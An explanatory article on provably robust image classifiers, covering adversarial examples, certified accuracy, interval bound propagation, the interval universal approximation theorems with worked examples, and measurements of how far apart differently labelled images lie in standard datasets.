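# Provably robust neural networks: do they exist, can they be built, and what do they guarantee for image classifiers?

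## What does it mean to prove that an image classifier is robust?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "dog". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn to do this from labelled examples. In 2014, Szegedy and colleagues made it widely known that a change to the picture too small for a person to notice can change the network's answer. A neural network is provably robust at an image if a program can prove that no change below a stated size will change its answer. Research on such networks combines machine learning with formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs mathematically.

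### Classifiers, adversarial examples and the epsilon-ball

The network receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in the standard test collection CIFAR-10, has 3,072 numbers because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The classifier is a function n that takes these numbers and returns one score per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, describes the function as a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants called biases, and applies an activation function. The usual choice in this field is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

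An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, though a person sees no relevant difference. The standard illustration is a slightly altered stop sign that the network classifies as a speed-limit sign.

Nobody can define mathematically which arrays of pixels show a dog, so there is no definition against which to prove a classifier correct. Bollig remarks that anyone who could write one probably wouldn't need a neural network. Proving robustness doesn't require such a definition, because it only involves comparing the network's output for one image with its outputs for neighbouring images.

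Most work on provable robustness defines "neighbouring" images by the largest difference between them in any single pixel value, a distance mathematicians call the l-infinity norm. The epsilon-ball around an image contains every input within distance ε of it. Under this norm the ball is a box, since each pixel value r may independently take any value from r − ε to r + ε. Image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and programs usually divide them by 255, which is why this literature gives ε as fractions such as 2/255. At ε = 2/255, a stored value of 100 may change to anything from 98 to 102. At ε = 8/255, it may change to anything from 92 to 108, a shift of up to about 3 per cent of the full range in either direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of these values, so even counting only whole-number values, the ball of radius 8/255 around it can hold 17 to the power 3,072 images.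 That number has 3,780 digits, far too many images to check one at a time.

A certificate is a proof that the classifier gives the same answer on the whole epsilon-ball around one input. If the network's answer at x is class t, the proof has to establish that

n(x′)ₜ − n(x′)ⱼ > 0 for every x′ in the ball and every other class j.

A certificate proves that a classifier's answer stays the same for all images within epsilon of a given image, but it doesn't prove that the answer is correct. A classifier that answers "dog" to every picture has a certificate at every image and for every epsilon, yet it is right only 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally frequent classes. Researchers therefore report several percentages. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and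 for which a given attack, a program that searches for adversarial examples, finds none. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which there is a certificate at the stated epsilon.

The share of images on which the network is both correct and robust lies between the certified and the empirical figure. A stronger attack can lower the empirical figure, and a stronger verifier can raise the certified figure, even if the network doesn't change. The gap between the two used to be large. In the CIFAR-10 results surveyed in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019), the best ordinary networks had a standard accuracy above 95 per cent and the best empirical robustness was above 50 per cent, but the best certified accuracy at 8/255 was 32.04 per cent, from a network with a standard accuracy of only 49.49 per cent.

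### Why surviving an attack is not a proof

The most common attack, projected gradient descent, starts from a random point in the epsilon-ball. It works out which small change to the pixels would most reduce the probability the network assigns to the correct class, makes that change, moves the result back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. Finding an adversarial example proves that the network is not robust within that ball, since anyone can run the network on the example and see the wrong answer. Failing to find one doesn't prove that the network is robust, because the search may have missed one.

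Researchers in the field distrust a failed attack as evidence of robustness, as their annual competition for verification programs shows. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem set on two small vision transformers, networks built on the attention mechanism of language models, at ε = 1/255. The team that proposed it discarded every CIFAR-10 image on which projected gradient descent, with 100 steps and 1,000 random restarts, had found an adversarial example, as well as those that a quick proof method could settle. It kept 100 of the remaining images per network. Although the attack had failed on all of them, the competition still sets them as open problems, and the team claims only that the filtering has "mostly" removed images with adversarial examples.

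### Sound and complete verification

A verifier is a program that looks for certificates. It is sound if it never certifies a false claim of robustness, and complete if, given enough time, it certifies every true one. Neither property is enough to make a verifier useful, because a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that certifies everything is complete.

The competition gives a verifier 10 points for a correct "holds" or "violated", nothing for running out of time, and deducts 150 points for a wrong result. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must supply an input that shows it, and the organisers check this by running the network on that input. They have no equally simple way to check a "holds", so a user has to rely on the verifier being sound.

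Sound and complete verifiers exist for ReLU networks because each ReLU has only two modes, active, when it passes its input on, and inactive, when it returns zero. Once the mode of every ReLU is fixed, the network reduces to linear arithmetic, and standard methods can decide whether those modes allow an adversarial example. But n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of modes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested its algorithm on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. The algorithm puts off fixing modes for as long as it can, and in practice it did not have to fix many of them at all. It proved several safety properties of these networks and some robustness properties.

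Katz and colleagues also showed why no such shortcut is likely to work in every case. Deciding whether some permitted input makes a ReLU network violate a given property is NP-complete. A proposed violation is quick to check, but no known algorithm always finds one, or rules it out, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) repaired flaws in the original proof without changing the result. The problem is hard even for simple networks: *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) established this for networks with a single layer, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) for networks only four neurons wide. Strictly speaking, these results classify the search for a violation, whereas a certificate has to show that there is none,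 a distinction that Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues point out in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020). The difference matters little for a complete verifier, because a fast method that always answered one question would also answer the other.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so particular networks can still be easy to verify. Much of the research on provable robustness is an attempt to find or train such networks.

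### Interval bound propagation

Certificates take less computation to obtain if the method is sound but not complete. A convex relaxation replaces the exact set of outputs the network can produce on the ball with a larger convex set that is easier to compute with. If the larger set contains no wrong answer, the network gives no wrong answer anywhere on the ball.

Interval bound propagation, or IBP, is the coarsest relaxation in common use. It computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer, from bounds on the input, so that each neuron costs two numbers where an ordinary run of the network costs one. Baader and colleagues give these rules:

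- addition: [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- negation: −[a, b] = [−b, −a]
- scaling by a number λ ≥ 0: λ · [a, b] = [λa, λb]
- ReLU: ReLU([a, b]) = [ReLU(a), ReLU(b)]

To subtract an interval, we negate it and add the result. To multiply an interval by a negative weight, we scale it by the weight's absolute value and then negate it, which changes the signs of the two ends and swaps them, so −3/2 times [0, 1/2] is [−3/4, 0]. A ReLU network needs no other operations, because its layers consist of weighted sums and ReLUs.

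To look for a certificate, the verifier starts with the interval [r − ε, r + ε] for each pixel value and applies the rules until it has an interval for each class score. If the lower end for the network's answer lies above the upper end for every other class, the proof is complete. The method is sound because every rule returns an interval that contains all the values its operation can produce, even when the rules are applied in sequence. If the intervals overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the network may have an adversarial example or the bounds may be too loose to prove that it has none.

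The rules can give loose bounds. For example, if x ranges over [0, 1], then x − x is always 0, but the rules give [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [0, 1] + [−1, 0] = [−1, 1]. The result is loose because the subtraction rule uses only the two ranges, which don't show that both operands are the same number. The upper bound of 1 would require the first x to be 1 and the second to be 0, which cannot happen.

### Two networks for one function

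The same loss of precision can make one network provable and another not, even when the two agree on every input. Baader and colleagues demonstrate this on the function f that equals 1 for x ≤ 0, falls along the line 1 − x between 0 and 1, and equals 0 for x ≥ 1. Two small ReLU networks, n₁ and n₂, compute f exactly. Going by the weights and intervals that Baader and colleagues draw, both networks begin with the same pair of neurons:

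h₁ = h₂ = ReLU(x/2).

They differ in the next layer. In n₁ its two neurons are

ReLU(1/2 − 3/2·h₁ + 1/2·h₂) and ReLU(1/2 + 1/2·h₁ − 3/2·h₂).

In n₂ both neurons are

ReLU(1/2 − 1/2·h₁ − 1/2·h₂).

Each network outputs the sum of its two second-layer neurons. Since h₁ and h₂ are always equal, −3/2 of one plus 1/2 of the other equals −1/2 of one plus −1/2 of the other. So for x between 0 and 1, every second-layer neuron in both networks has the value 1/2 − x/2, and both networks output 1 − x.

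Now let x range over [0, 1] and apply the interval rules.

| Quantity | True range | IBP bounds in n₁ | IBP bounds in n₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ | [0, 1/2] | [0, 1/2] | [0, 1/2] |
| second-layer neuron before its ReLU | [0, 1/2] | [−1/4, 3/4] | [0, 1/2] |
| second-layer neuron after its ReLU | [0, 1/2] | [0, 3/4] | [0, 1/2] |
| output | [0, 1] | [0, 3/2] | [0, 1] |

In n₁ the interval for a second-layer neuron is 1/2 + [−3/4, 0] + [0, 1/4]. The neuron never reaches the upper end of 3/4, because that would require one of h₁ and h₂ to be 0 while the other is 1/2, and the two are always equal. In n₂ both weights are negative, so the neuron reaches its upper end when h₁ = h₂ = 0. This occurs at x = 0, and the bounds are exact.

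Suppose a safety rule requires the output to stay below 5/4. Both networks satisfy it, but IBP can prove this only for n₂. A complete verifier would prove it for both. One way to get closer to completeness is to split the problem. If IBP treats [0, 1/2] and [1/2, 1] separately, the bounds for n₁ are [1/4, 5/4] and [0, 3/4], so the overshoot above the true maximum drops from 1/2 to 1/4. Cutting the range into k equal pieces leaves an overshoot of 1/(2k). This takes little computation with one input, but with 3,072 inputs, halving every range once produces 2 to the power 3,072 boxes. Verifiers can split on the modes of individual ReLUs instead. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, combines splitting of this general kind with tighter bounds than those of IBP, but the number of cases can still grow exponentially.

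Whether a network can be proven robust depends on its particular weights as well as the function it computes. If IBP cannot verify an accurate and robust classifier, it may still verify another network that gives identical answers. It therefore makes sense to ask whether provable networks exist before asking how to train them.

### What the classical approximation theorem leaves open

There is a well-known theorem about which functions neural networks can represent. The universal approximation theorem, due to Cybenko and to Hornik and colleagues, both in 1989, states that for every continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a neural network n with

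|f(x) − n(x)| ≤ δ for every x in the set.

A network with one hidden layer, meaning one layer between input and output, can approximate any continuous function if that layer has enough neurons. Wang and colleagues explain the idea with step functions. A neuron can imitate a step, a step up followed by a step down makes a block, and enough narrow blocks side by side approximate any continuous curve.

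This already implies that robust networks can exist. Suppose an ideal classifier f labels an image correctly, and its score for the right class exceeds every other score by more than 2δ throughout the epsilon-ball. A network whose scores are all within δ of those of f must then give the same answer on the whole ball, so it is robust, and a complete verifier would confirm this given enough time. Baader and colleagues accept that the classical theorem is sufficient for anyone with such a verifier.

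It does not guarantee an easy proof, however, because the theorem compares f and n at single points, while a certificate covers a whole box of inputs. Both n₁ and n₂ match f exactly at every point, but IBP can handle only one of them. The step construction can make the bounds much looser. For example, the function that equals 1 everywhere between 0 and 10 can be built from ten blocks of width 1, each computed as one step minus another. For x in [0.5, 9.5] the true output is always 1, but IBP treats the two steps of a block as unrelated, just as it did with x − x. It therefore gives each of the two outer blocks the range [0, 1] and each of the eight inner ones the range [−1, 1], which add up to [−8, 10]. With a hundred narrower blocks, the range would be about ten times as wide, so refining the approximation loosens the bounds in this construction. An easy proof requires a network whose interval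 bounds, and not just its values, stay close to f. Baader and colleagues proved in 2019 that such a ReLU network exists for every continuous f.

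## Do accurate networks with automatic robustness proofs exist?

The theorem of Baader and colleagues covers any continuous function f on a compact set Γ, meaning a closed and bounded set of inputs, such as all images with pixel values from 0 to 1. Let B be a box in Γ, for example the epsilon-ball around an image. Let l and u be the smallest and largest values of f on B, and let n#(B) be the interval that IBP returns when it runs the network n on B. The theorem is:

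For every continuous f on Γ and every δ > 0, there is a ReLU network n such that, for every box B in Γ,

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ n#(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ].

The symbol ⊆ means the interval on its left lies inside the one on its right. Both ends of the IBP bounds are therefore within δ of the ends of f's true range. A network with this property is an interval approximation of f. If there is an accurate and robust function to approximate, there is also an accurate network whose robustness IBP can prove.

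The network depends on f and δ but not on the box, so a single network has tight bounds around every image and for every ε.

Certificates rely on the right-hand inclusion, which also implies the left-hand one. A single input x is a box with l = u = f(x), and IBP on it returns n(x), so the right-hand inclusion gives |n(x) − f(x)| ≤ δ, which is the classical approximation theorem. The network's output is therefore at most l + δ at the point of B where f takes its smallest value l. Since IBP is sound, the lower end of n#(B) is also at most l + δ. The same argument works at the upper end. The bounds need not contain all of [l, u], because n only approximates f.

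IBP is a very coarse relaxation, so the result also holds for tighter ones. It holds for other ways of measuring distance between images too, because boxes can cover a ball of any shape.

### Cutting the function into slices

The proof is a recipe for building n. It begins by cutting f horizontally into N slices of height δ/2. If ξ₀ is the smallest value of f on Γ, the edges of the slices are at the heights ξₖ = ξ₀ + k·δ/2, and the top edge is at the largest value of f. (If the slices don't fit exactly, a slightly smaller δ makes them fit.) Slice k is the function

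- fₖ(x) = 0 where f(x) is below the slice,
- fₖ(x) = f(x) − ξₖ where f(x) is inside the slice,
- fₖ(x) = δ/2 where f(x) is above the slice.

Adding all the slices to ξ₀ gives back f. For example, if ξ₀ = 0, each slice is 0.5 high and f(x) = 1.1, the slices contribute 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0 from then on.

The recipe then replaces each slice with a small ReLU network nₖ, which outputs 1 where f is clearly above the slice and 0 where f is clearly below it. The whole network is

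n(x) = ξ₀ + (δ/2) · (n₀(x) + n₁(x) + … + n_{N−1}(x)).

Each nₖ indicates whether f(x) lies above a certain height. Its output only needs to range from 0 to 1, so the recipe can clip both its values and its interval bounds to that range. A slice can therefore add at most δ/2 to the error, however loose the bounds are inside nₖ.

The recipe also has to make IBP exact, or nearly so, on most of the slices. If IBP were off by δ/2 on all N slices, the errors would add up to the full height of f and the bounds would be worthless.

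### A bump for every grid box

A continuous function on a compact set is uniformly continuous, so there is a whole number M such that f changes by at most δ/2 whenever each input number changes by at most 1/M. Baader and colleagues lay a grid with spacing 1/M over the inputs. A grid box is any box with its corners on the grid, and it may span many cells.

For slice k, the recipe takes every box on which f stays at least one full slice height above the slice's top edge and rounds it outwards to the smallest grid box that contains it. The resulting list is finite because there are only finitely many grid boxes. For each grid box c on the list, the recipe builds a local bump φ_c, a small network that equals 1 on c and falls to 0 before it reaches the next grid points. The network nₖ adds up these bumps and clips the sum s at 1 with one ReLU, by computing 1 − ReLU(1 − s).

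The list has to include grid boxes that span many cells. Suppose f is high enough on a box B that spans ten cells. With only one bump per cell, IBP would return [0, 1] for each of the ten bumps, because each is 1 on one part of B and 0 on another. The sum would be [0, 10] and the clipped sum [0, 1], so IBP couldn't prove that the slice is switched on. The block construction for the constant function failed in a similar way, since no single block covered the whole box. In the recipe of Baader and colleagues, one grid box on the list contains B, and its bump has the interval [1, 1]. The other bumps can't be negative, so the sum is at least 1 and clipping it gives [1, 1].

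IBP is also exact where f is low. Rounding a box outwards moves its sides by less than 1/M, over which f can fall by at most δ/2, so f is still at or above the slice's top edge everywhere on c. The sloping sides of the bump extend less than another 1/M, and f is still at or above the slice's bottom edge there. If f is at least one slice height below the bottom edge on all of B, then B lies outside every bump, and IBP returns [0, 0].

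Making a bump from ReLUs takes some care, because a network that computes the right bump can still have loose interval bounds. For each of the m input numbers, Baader and colleagues use two steep ramps, one for each side of c, and clip both at 1. The bump is the minimum of these 2m ramps, cut off at 0. A ReLU network can compute the minimum of two numbers as

min(x, y) = ½ · [ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x)],

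and it can find the minimum of more numbers by nesting this formula. When x and y both range over [0, 1], IBP returns [−1, 1] for the formula, although the true range is [0, 1]. The excess below zero does no harm, since the final ReLU removes it. The upper end is more delicate. Outside the bump at least one ramp is negative, which makes the true minimum negative, but each level of nesting can move IBP's upper bound halfway towards 1, and after enough levels the bound could become positive.

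Making the ramps steep enough solves this problem. Each ramp falls to 1 − ℓ by the next grid point, where ℓ = 2^(⌈log₂ 2m⌉ + 1) and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. Moving halfway towards 1 turns 1 − 2ʳ into 1 − 2ʳ⁻¹, so a bound that starts at 1 − 2ʳ needs r moves to reach 0. With this ℓ, the upper bound can't rise above 0 before the nesting ends. For a CIFAR-10 image, with m = 3,072, ℓ is 16,384.

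### Why the errors of the slices do not add up

Let l be the smallest value of f on any box B, and let p be the slice containing l. For every slice from p − 2 downwards, f is at least one slice height above the slice's top edge everywhere on B, so IBP returns exactly [1, 1]. These slices raise the lower bound to at least ξₚ₋₁. Since l is at most ξₚ₊₁, the lower bound is at most two slice heights (δ) below l.

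The upper end works the same way. If the largest value u lies in slice q, IBP returns [0, 0] for every slice from q + 2 upwards, so the upper bound is at most ξ_{q+2}, which is no more than δ above u. IBP returns [0, 1] for the slices well between l and u, which is correct because f passes from below these slices to above them within B.

By this count, at most four slices can make the bounds less precise, two at each end of the range. This limit doesn't depend on the number of slices, so thinner slices give tighter bounds, unlike narrower blocks in the step construction.

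Baader and colleagues illustrate the recipe with f(x) = −x³ + 3x on [−2, 2]. Its values range from −2 to 2, so each of the five slices is 4/5 high, and δ = 8/5. On the box [−1, 1], the true range is [−2, 2], and IBP returns [−2, 6/5]. The table shows the results of applying the rules above to this box and, for comparison, to the smaller box [1/2, 1].

| Slice | Heights it covers | nₖ is 1 where f is at least | IBP on [−1, 1] | IBP on [1/2, 1] |
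|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 to −6/5 | −2/5 | [0, 1] | [1, 1] |
| 1 | −6/5 to −2/5 | 2/5 | [0, 1] | [1, 1] |
| 2 | −2/5 to 2/5 | 6/5 | [0, 1] | [1, 1] |
| 3 | 2/5 to 6/5 | 2 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| 4 | 6/5 to 2 | 14/5 (never) | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
| Network output | | | [−2, 6/5] | [2/5, 6/5] |
| True range of f | | | [−2, 2] | [11/8, 2] |

The upper bound on [−1, 1] is 6/5 because the top slice never switches on. It would do so only if f reached 14/5, and the maximum of f is 2. The other four slices can each contribute up to 4/5, which gives −2 + 4 · 4/5 = 6/5. This is one slice height below the maximum of f, well within δ. On [1/2, 1], the three lowest slices are exact, and the bounds are off by 39/40 at the lower end and 4/5 at the upper end. The bounds are coarse because there are only five slices. With 400 slices, δ would be 0.02.

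For comparison, interval arithmetic on the formula itself over the box [−1, 1] gives [−1, 1] + [−3, 3] = [−4, 4], because its rules treat −x³ and 3x as unrelated.

### Activation functions other than ReLU

The recipe uses ReLUs to clip and to take minimums, but the theorem doesn't depend on them. Wang, Albarghouthi and Jha (2020) showed in *Abstract Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* that it holds for a much wider class of activation functions. They revised the paper with Gautam Prakriya and published it in 2022 at POPL, a programming languages conference, as *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*.

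The revised version calls these activation functions squashable. A function t is squashable if it approaches one value far to the left and a larger value far to the right, and never leaves the range between them. It also counts as squashable if ordinary network operations can build such a function from copies of t. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), rises from 0 to 1 and qualifies directly, as does the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from −1 to 1. ReLU grows without limit on the right, so it needs the second route, and Wang and colleagues use the construction

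t(1 − t(−x)).

With t = ReLU, this function is 0 for x ≤ −1, 1 + x for x between −1 and 0, and 1 for x ≥ 0. Softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), is a smooth version of ReLU. With t = softplus, the function rises from a limit of 0 towards ln(1 + e), or about 1.31, and rescaling can turn these two limits into 0 and 1.

The first version of the paper used t(x) − t(x − 1) instead. For ReLU this also rises from 0 to 1, but its interval bounds are poor. For x in [1, 10] the true value is always 1, yet IBP computes [1, 10] − [0, 9] = [−8, 10]. It loses precision because the input occurs twice, as in x − x. In t(1 − t(−x)) the input occurs only once. IBP computes ReLU([−10, −1]) = [0, 0], then 1 − 0 = 1, and returns the exact value, [1, 1].

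A squashable function t may rise slowly, but the recipe needs something close to a step. Wang and colleagues make t steeper by dilation, which means multiplying its input by a large factor μ. Suppose t is within θ of 0 for inputs below −D and within θ of 1 for inputs above D. If the grid spacing is h, setting μ = 2D/h makes t(μx) rise from below θ to above 1 − θ as x increases by h. For example, the sigmoid is above 0.99 for inputs over about 4.6, so with a grid spacing of 0.1, setting μ = 92 makes it rise from under 0.01 to over 0.99 between x = −0.05 and x = 0.05.

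Subtracting one such step from another gives a one-dimensional bump. IBP treats these two steps as unrelated too, but the proof only needs precise bounds in two cases. If B lies inside the grid box, the first step is close to 1 and the second is close to 0 throughout B. If B lies outside the grid box and beyond the bump's sloping sides, both steps are close to 0 or both are close to 1. In either case the steps barely vary over B, so IBP loses almost no precision.

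For m dimensions, Wang and colleagues add up the m one-dimensional bumps and apply another steep step, which switches on only if the sum is close to m. No bump can exceed 1, so the others cannot make up for one that is near 0. This requires θ to be at most 1/(4m + 2), which is 1/12,290 for a CIFAR-10 image.

The rest of the proof follows Baader and colleagues. Functions such as the sigmoid never quite reach 0 or 1, which adds a little imprecision to every slice. Wang and colleagues compensate by using slices of height δ/3. They also point out that the theorem cannot extend to networks with polynomial activation functions. Leshno and colleagues showed in 1993 that the classical approximation theorem fails for these networks, and the interval version implies the classical one.

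### From an ideal classifier to a provable network

Wang and colleagues apply this theorem about functions and ranges to classification in their Theorem 7.4. They consider a two-class classifier with a single output f(x), where a value below 0.5 means one class and any other value means the other. The classifier is ε-robust on a set of images M if, for each image x in M, it assigns every input in the ε-ball around x to the same class as x. A network N is provably robust on M if the IBP interval for each of these balls lies entirely below 0.5 or entirely at or above it.

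**Theorem 7.4.** Suppose f is continuous and ε-robust on M, and f never equals 0.5 on any of the balls. Then for every squashable activation function there is a network N that gives every image in M the same class as f does and is provably robust on M.

The proof takes four steps.

1. Let δ′ be the smallest distance between f(z) and 0.5 over all inputs z in all the balls. This is the margin of the classifier, and the proof takes it to be above zero.
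2. Choose any δ smaller than δ′. By the interval approximation theorem, there is a network N whose IBP bounds are within δ of the true range of f on every box.
3. Take an image x in M with f(x) < 0.5. Since f is robust, it stays below 0.5 on the whole ball, and by the definition of the margin it stays at or below 0.5 − δ′. The upper IBP bound for N is then at most 0.5 − δ′ + δ, which is less than 0.5. This proves that N gives the same class throughout the ball.
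4. The image x is itself in the ball, so N(x) is also below 0.5, and N agrees with f. If f(x) is above 0.5, the same argument applies to the lower bound.

If f labels every image in M correctly, as an ideal classifier does, then N has a certified accuracy of 100 per cent on M.

Consider images with a single pixel x between 0 and 1, and let f(x) = x, so that the classifier separates dark pixels from bright ones at a threshold of 0.5. Let M contain the images 0.2 and 0.8, and let ε = 0.2. The balls are [0, 0.4] and [0.6, 1]. Their points closest to the threshold are 0.4 and 0.6, so the margin is 0.1, and any δ below 0.1 works. With δ = 0.08, the upper bound on the first ball is at most 0.48 and the lower bound on the second is at least 0.52.

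The ReLU recipe gives these bounds explicitly. It uses 25 slices of height 0.04 and a grid with the same spacing. On [0, 0.4], nine slices can switch on and none is certain to, so IBP returns [0, 0.36]. On [0.6, 1], 14 slices are certainly on and ten more may be, so it returns [0.56, 0.96]. Both intervals lie on the correct side of 0.5. (This f is so simple that a network returning x unchanged would do even better. The theorem is useful for functions with no such shortcut.)

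The network is only as robust as f. An image at 0.45 would get no certificate because its ball, [0.25, 0.65], includes 0.5, where f changes class.

A ball must also lie inside the set on which f is defined. The ball around an image with a pixel value of 0 extends below 0, where there are no images. Cutting the ball off at 0 solves this, since what remains is still a box.

### When the margin shrinks to zero

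The theorem requires that an ideal classifier f exists and that its margin is bounded away from zero across all the balls. Wang and colleagues assume that f exists, because their proof has to start from some classifier. For the margin, they require only that f never equals 0.5 on any ball, which they describe as ruling out the corner case of a point exactly on the boundary.

This requirement is enough for a finite set of images. On each closed ball, the continuous function f attains its smallest distance from 0.5, which is positive because f is never 0.5 there. The smallest of these finitely many distances is therefore positive too. Wang and colleagues note that M is typically finite in practice. Even the set of all images that a file format can store is finite, but its margin may be tiny, which would require very thin slices and a very fine grid.

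If M is infinite, there may be no margin. In the one-pixel example, let M contain every image below 0.3. The ball around each image ends short of 0.5, but the balls come arbitrarily close to 0.5, so no positive δ is smaller than all their distances from it. The proof needs such a δ and so doesn't apply, although in this case the network that returns x still works.

With two pixels, the conclusion itself can fail. Suppose f crosses 0.5 on a circle, and let M be the set of images whose ball, here a small square, doesn't touch the circle. Then f is robust on M and never equals 0.5 on any of the squares. Some squares inside the circle have corners arbitrarily close to its upper right arc, and so do some squares outside it. A network that agreed with f on all of these squares would have to change class exactly along the arc. No ReLU network can do this, because it consists of finitely many linear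 pieces and can only follow a curve with straight segments. Theorem 7.4 as worded permits this M, so it needs the positive margin as an explicit condition. Requiring M to be compact is enough, because the union of the balls is then also compact and f attains its smallest distance from 0.5 on it.

### More than two classes

Most image classifiers have more than two classes, and so more than one output. Both teams extend the approximation theorem to several outputs by building a separate network for each. This doesn't immediately give certificates, because IBP bounds each score separately. Suppose that on some ball one score is s + 1 and another is s, where s varies from 0 to 4. The first score is always larger, but its range is [1, 5] and the other's is [0, 4]. These ranges overlap, so even perfect bounds on the two scores don't prove that the first is larger.

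Wang and colleagues deal with this in an appendix by changing the function before they approximate it. They keep the absolute value of the winning score and set all the others to zero, which separates the ranges. Their argument assumes that no two scores ever tie for first place. This is too strong an assumption on a connected set of images, such as all images with pixel values from 0 to 1, because a continuous classifier can't change class without a tie, so one without ties would give every image the same class. If ties are allowed, the changed function can jump where the winner changes, and the approximation theorem no longer applies.

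A different change of function repairs the argument. For each class i, let

gᵢ(x) = max(0, fᵢ(x) − the largest of the other scores).

This function is continuous and equals 0 at a tie. On a ball where class i always wins, gᵢ is positive and every other g is 0. If, for every class i, gᵢ is at least δ′ on all the balls where class i wins, we can approximate every g to within some δ below δ′/2. The IBP lower bound for the winning class is then at least δ′ − δ, which is more than δ, and the upper bound for every other class is at most δ, so the intervals don't overlap and IBP certifies the ball. The margin condition is the same as for two classes, except that the margin is now the gap between the best and second-best scores.

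### What the theorems promise about training

Baader and colleagues also apply their theorem to existing networks. A trained network n′ is a continuous function, so it can take the place of f. The theorem then implies that there is another network n that is as accurate as n′, and for which IBP finds as many certificates as a complete verifier finds for n′. For a finite test set, this follows from the margin argument, because a network that passes complete verification on a closed ball has a positive margin there. This version doesn't need an ideal classifier, and it covers any robustness that n′ has, whether or not anyone has proven it.

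They conclude that if training doesn't produce n, either the network was too small or the optimiser, the program that adjusts the weights, failed. Low certified accuracy therefore doesn't show that interval bounds are too crude for accurate classifiers.

Baader and colleagues say explicitly that they offer no method for training such a network. Their proof is constructive, but they present it as an existence result and leave to future work how large the network is and how hard it is to find by standard optimisation. Wang and colleagues claim that one can "always construct" provably robust networks with almost any practical activation function, but they add that their construction is exponential in size and that no efficient construction exists. Both proofs assume exact real arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) gives a counterpart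 for the rounded arithmetic that computers use.

The recipe can't replace training because choosing the bumps for each slice requires knowing on which boxes f stays above a given height. If f is an existing network n′, finding this out means solving a verification problem, of the kind that complete verifiers solve, for every grid box and every slice. Building a network with easy proofs therefore requires hard proofs first. If f is the ideal classifier, the recipe can't be used at all, because nobody has a program that computes f.

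## Is there an ideal robust image classifier to approximate?

Wang and colleagues assume in Theorem 7.4 that a correct and robust classifier exists. Whether one does depends on the images and on ε, not on neural networks.

The assumption has two parts. The epsilon-balls around differently labelled images must not overlap, because a classifier can't give one input two answers. Anyone who has the images can check this by measuring the distances between them. The label must also stay correct throughout each ball, meaning that people must still see the same thing in the altered images. The usual argument for this is that the changes are tiny, and that a picture of a dog ordinarily still looks like a dog when each pixel value changes by at most 8/255.

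### How far apart differently labelled images are

If the balls around a dog image and a cat image share a point, that point is within ε of both images, so the images are at most 2ε apart. Conversely, if two images are at most 2ε apart, their midpoint lies in both balls. A labelling can therefore be correct on every image and constant on every ball exactly when all differently labelled images are more than 2ε apart.

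Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured these distances under the l-infinity norm in four datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains photographs from some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For every training image, they found the closest training image with a different label, and they did the same for every test image. The last column of the table is half the smaller of the two distances.

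| Dataset | Usual ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Balls stay apart for ε below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.368 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 (27/255) |
| SVHN | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 (12/255) |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 (23/255) |

All four datasets pass at the usual ε after some cleaning. Yang and colleagues dropped three of SVHN's 73,257 training images: one very noisy picture and two copies of another picture with conflicting labels. No classifier, robust or not, can label both copies correctly. Restricted ImageNet had three such pairs and two noisy images.

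These distances are large partly because two photographs nearly always differ a lot in at least one pixel value. The measurements exclude pairs of test images, which would have to be just as far apart for certified accuracy on the test set to reach 100 per cent.

### A robust classifier made of distances

Yang and colleagues use the separation to define an explicit classifier. For each class i, let dᵢ(x) be the distance from the input x to the nearest image with label i. The classifier chooses the class with the smallest dᵢ(x).

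If a CIFAR-10 image of a dog is changed by at most 8/255, the altered image is at most 8/255 from the nearest dog image, since the original is that close. The original is at least 54/255 from every image of another class, so the altered image is at least 46/255 from all of them. For every such change, the nearest dog image is therefore closer than any image of another class by at least 38/255, and classifying by the nearest image gives "dog".

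The distances also vary continuously with x, so this classifier meets the conditions of the approximation theorem, including the positive margin. Therefore, some ReLU network classifies all the separated images correctly, and IBP can certify it on each of them.

This proves only that such a network exists, because the distances depend on the label of every image, including the test images. Measuring distances to the training images alone would give an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier, which could misclassify a test image of a dog if a training cat happened to be closer than any training dog. Yang and colleagues note that the two classifiers coincide only in the limit of infinitely many images.

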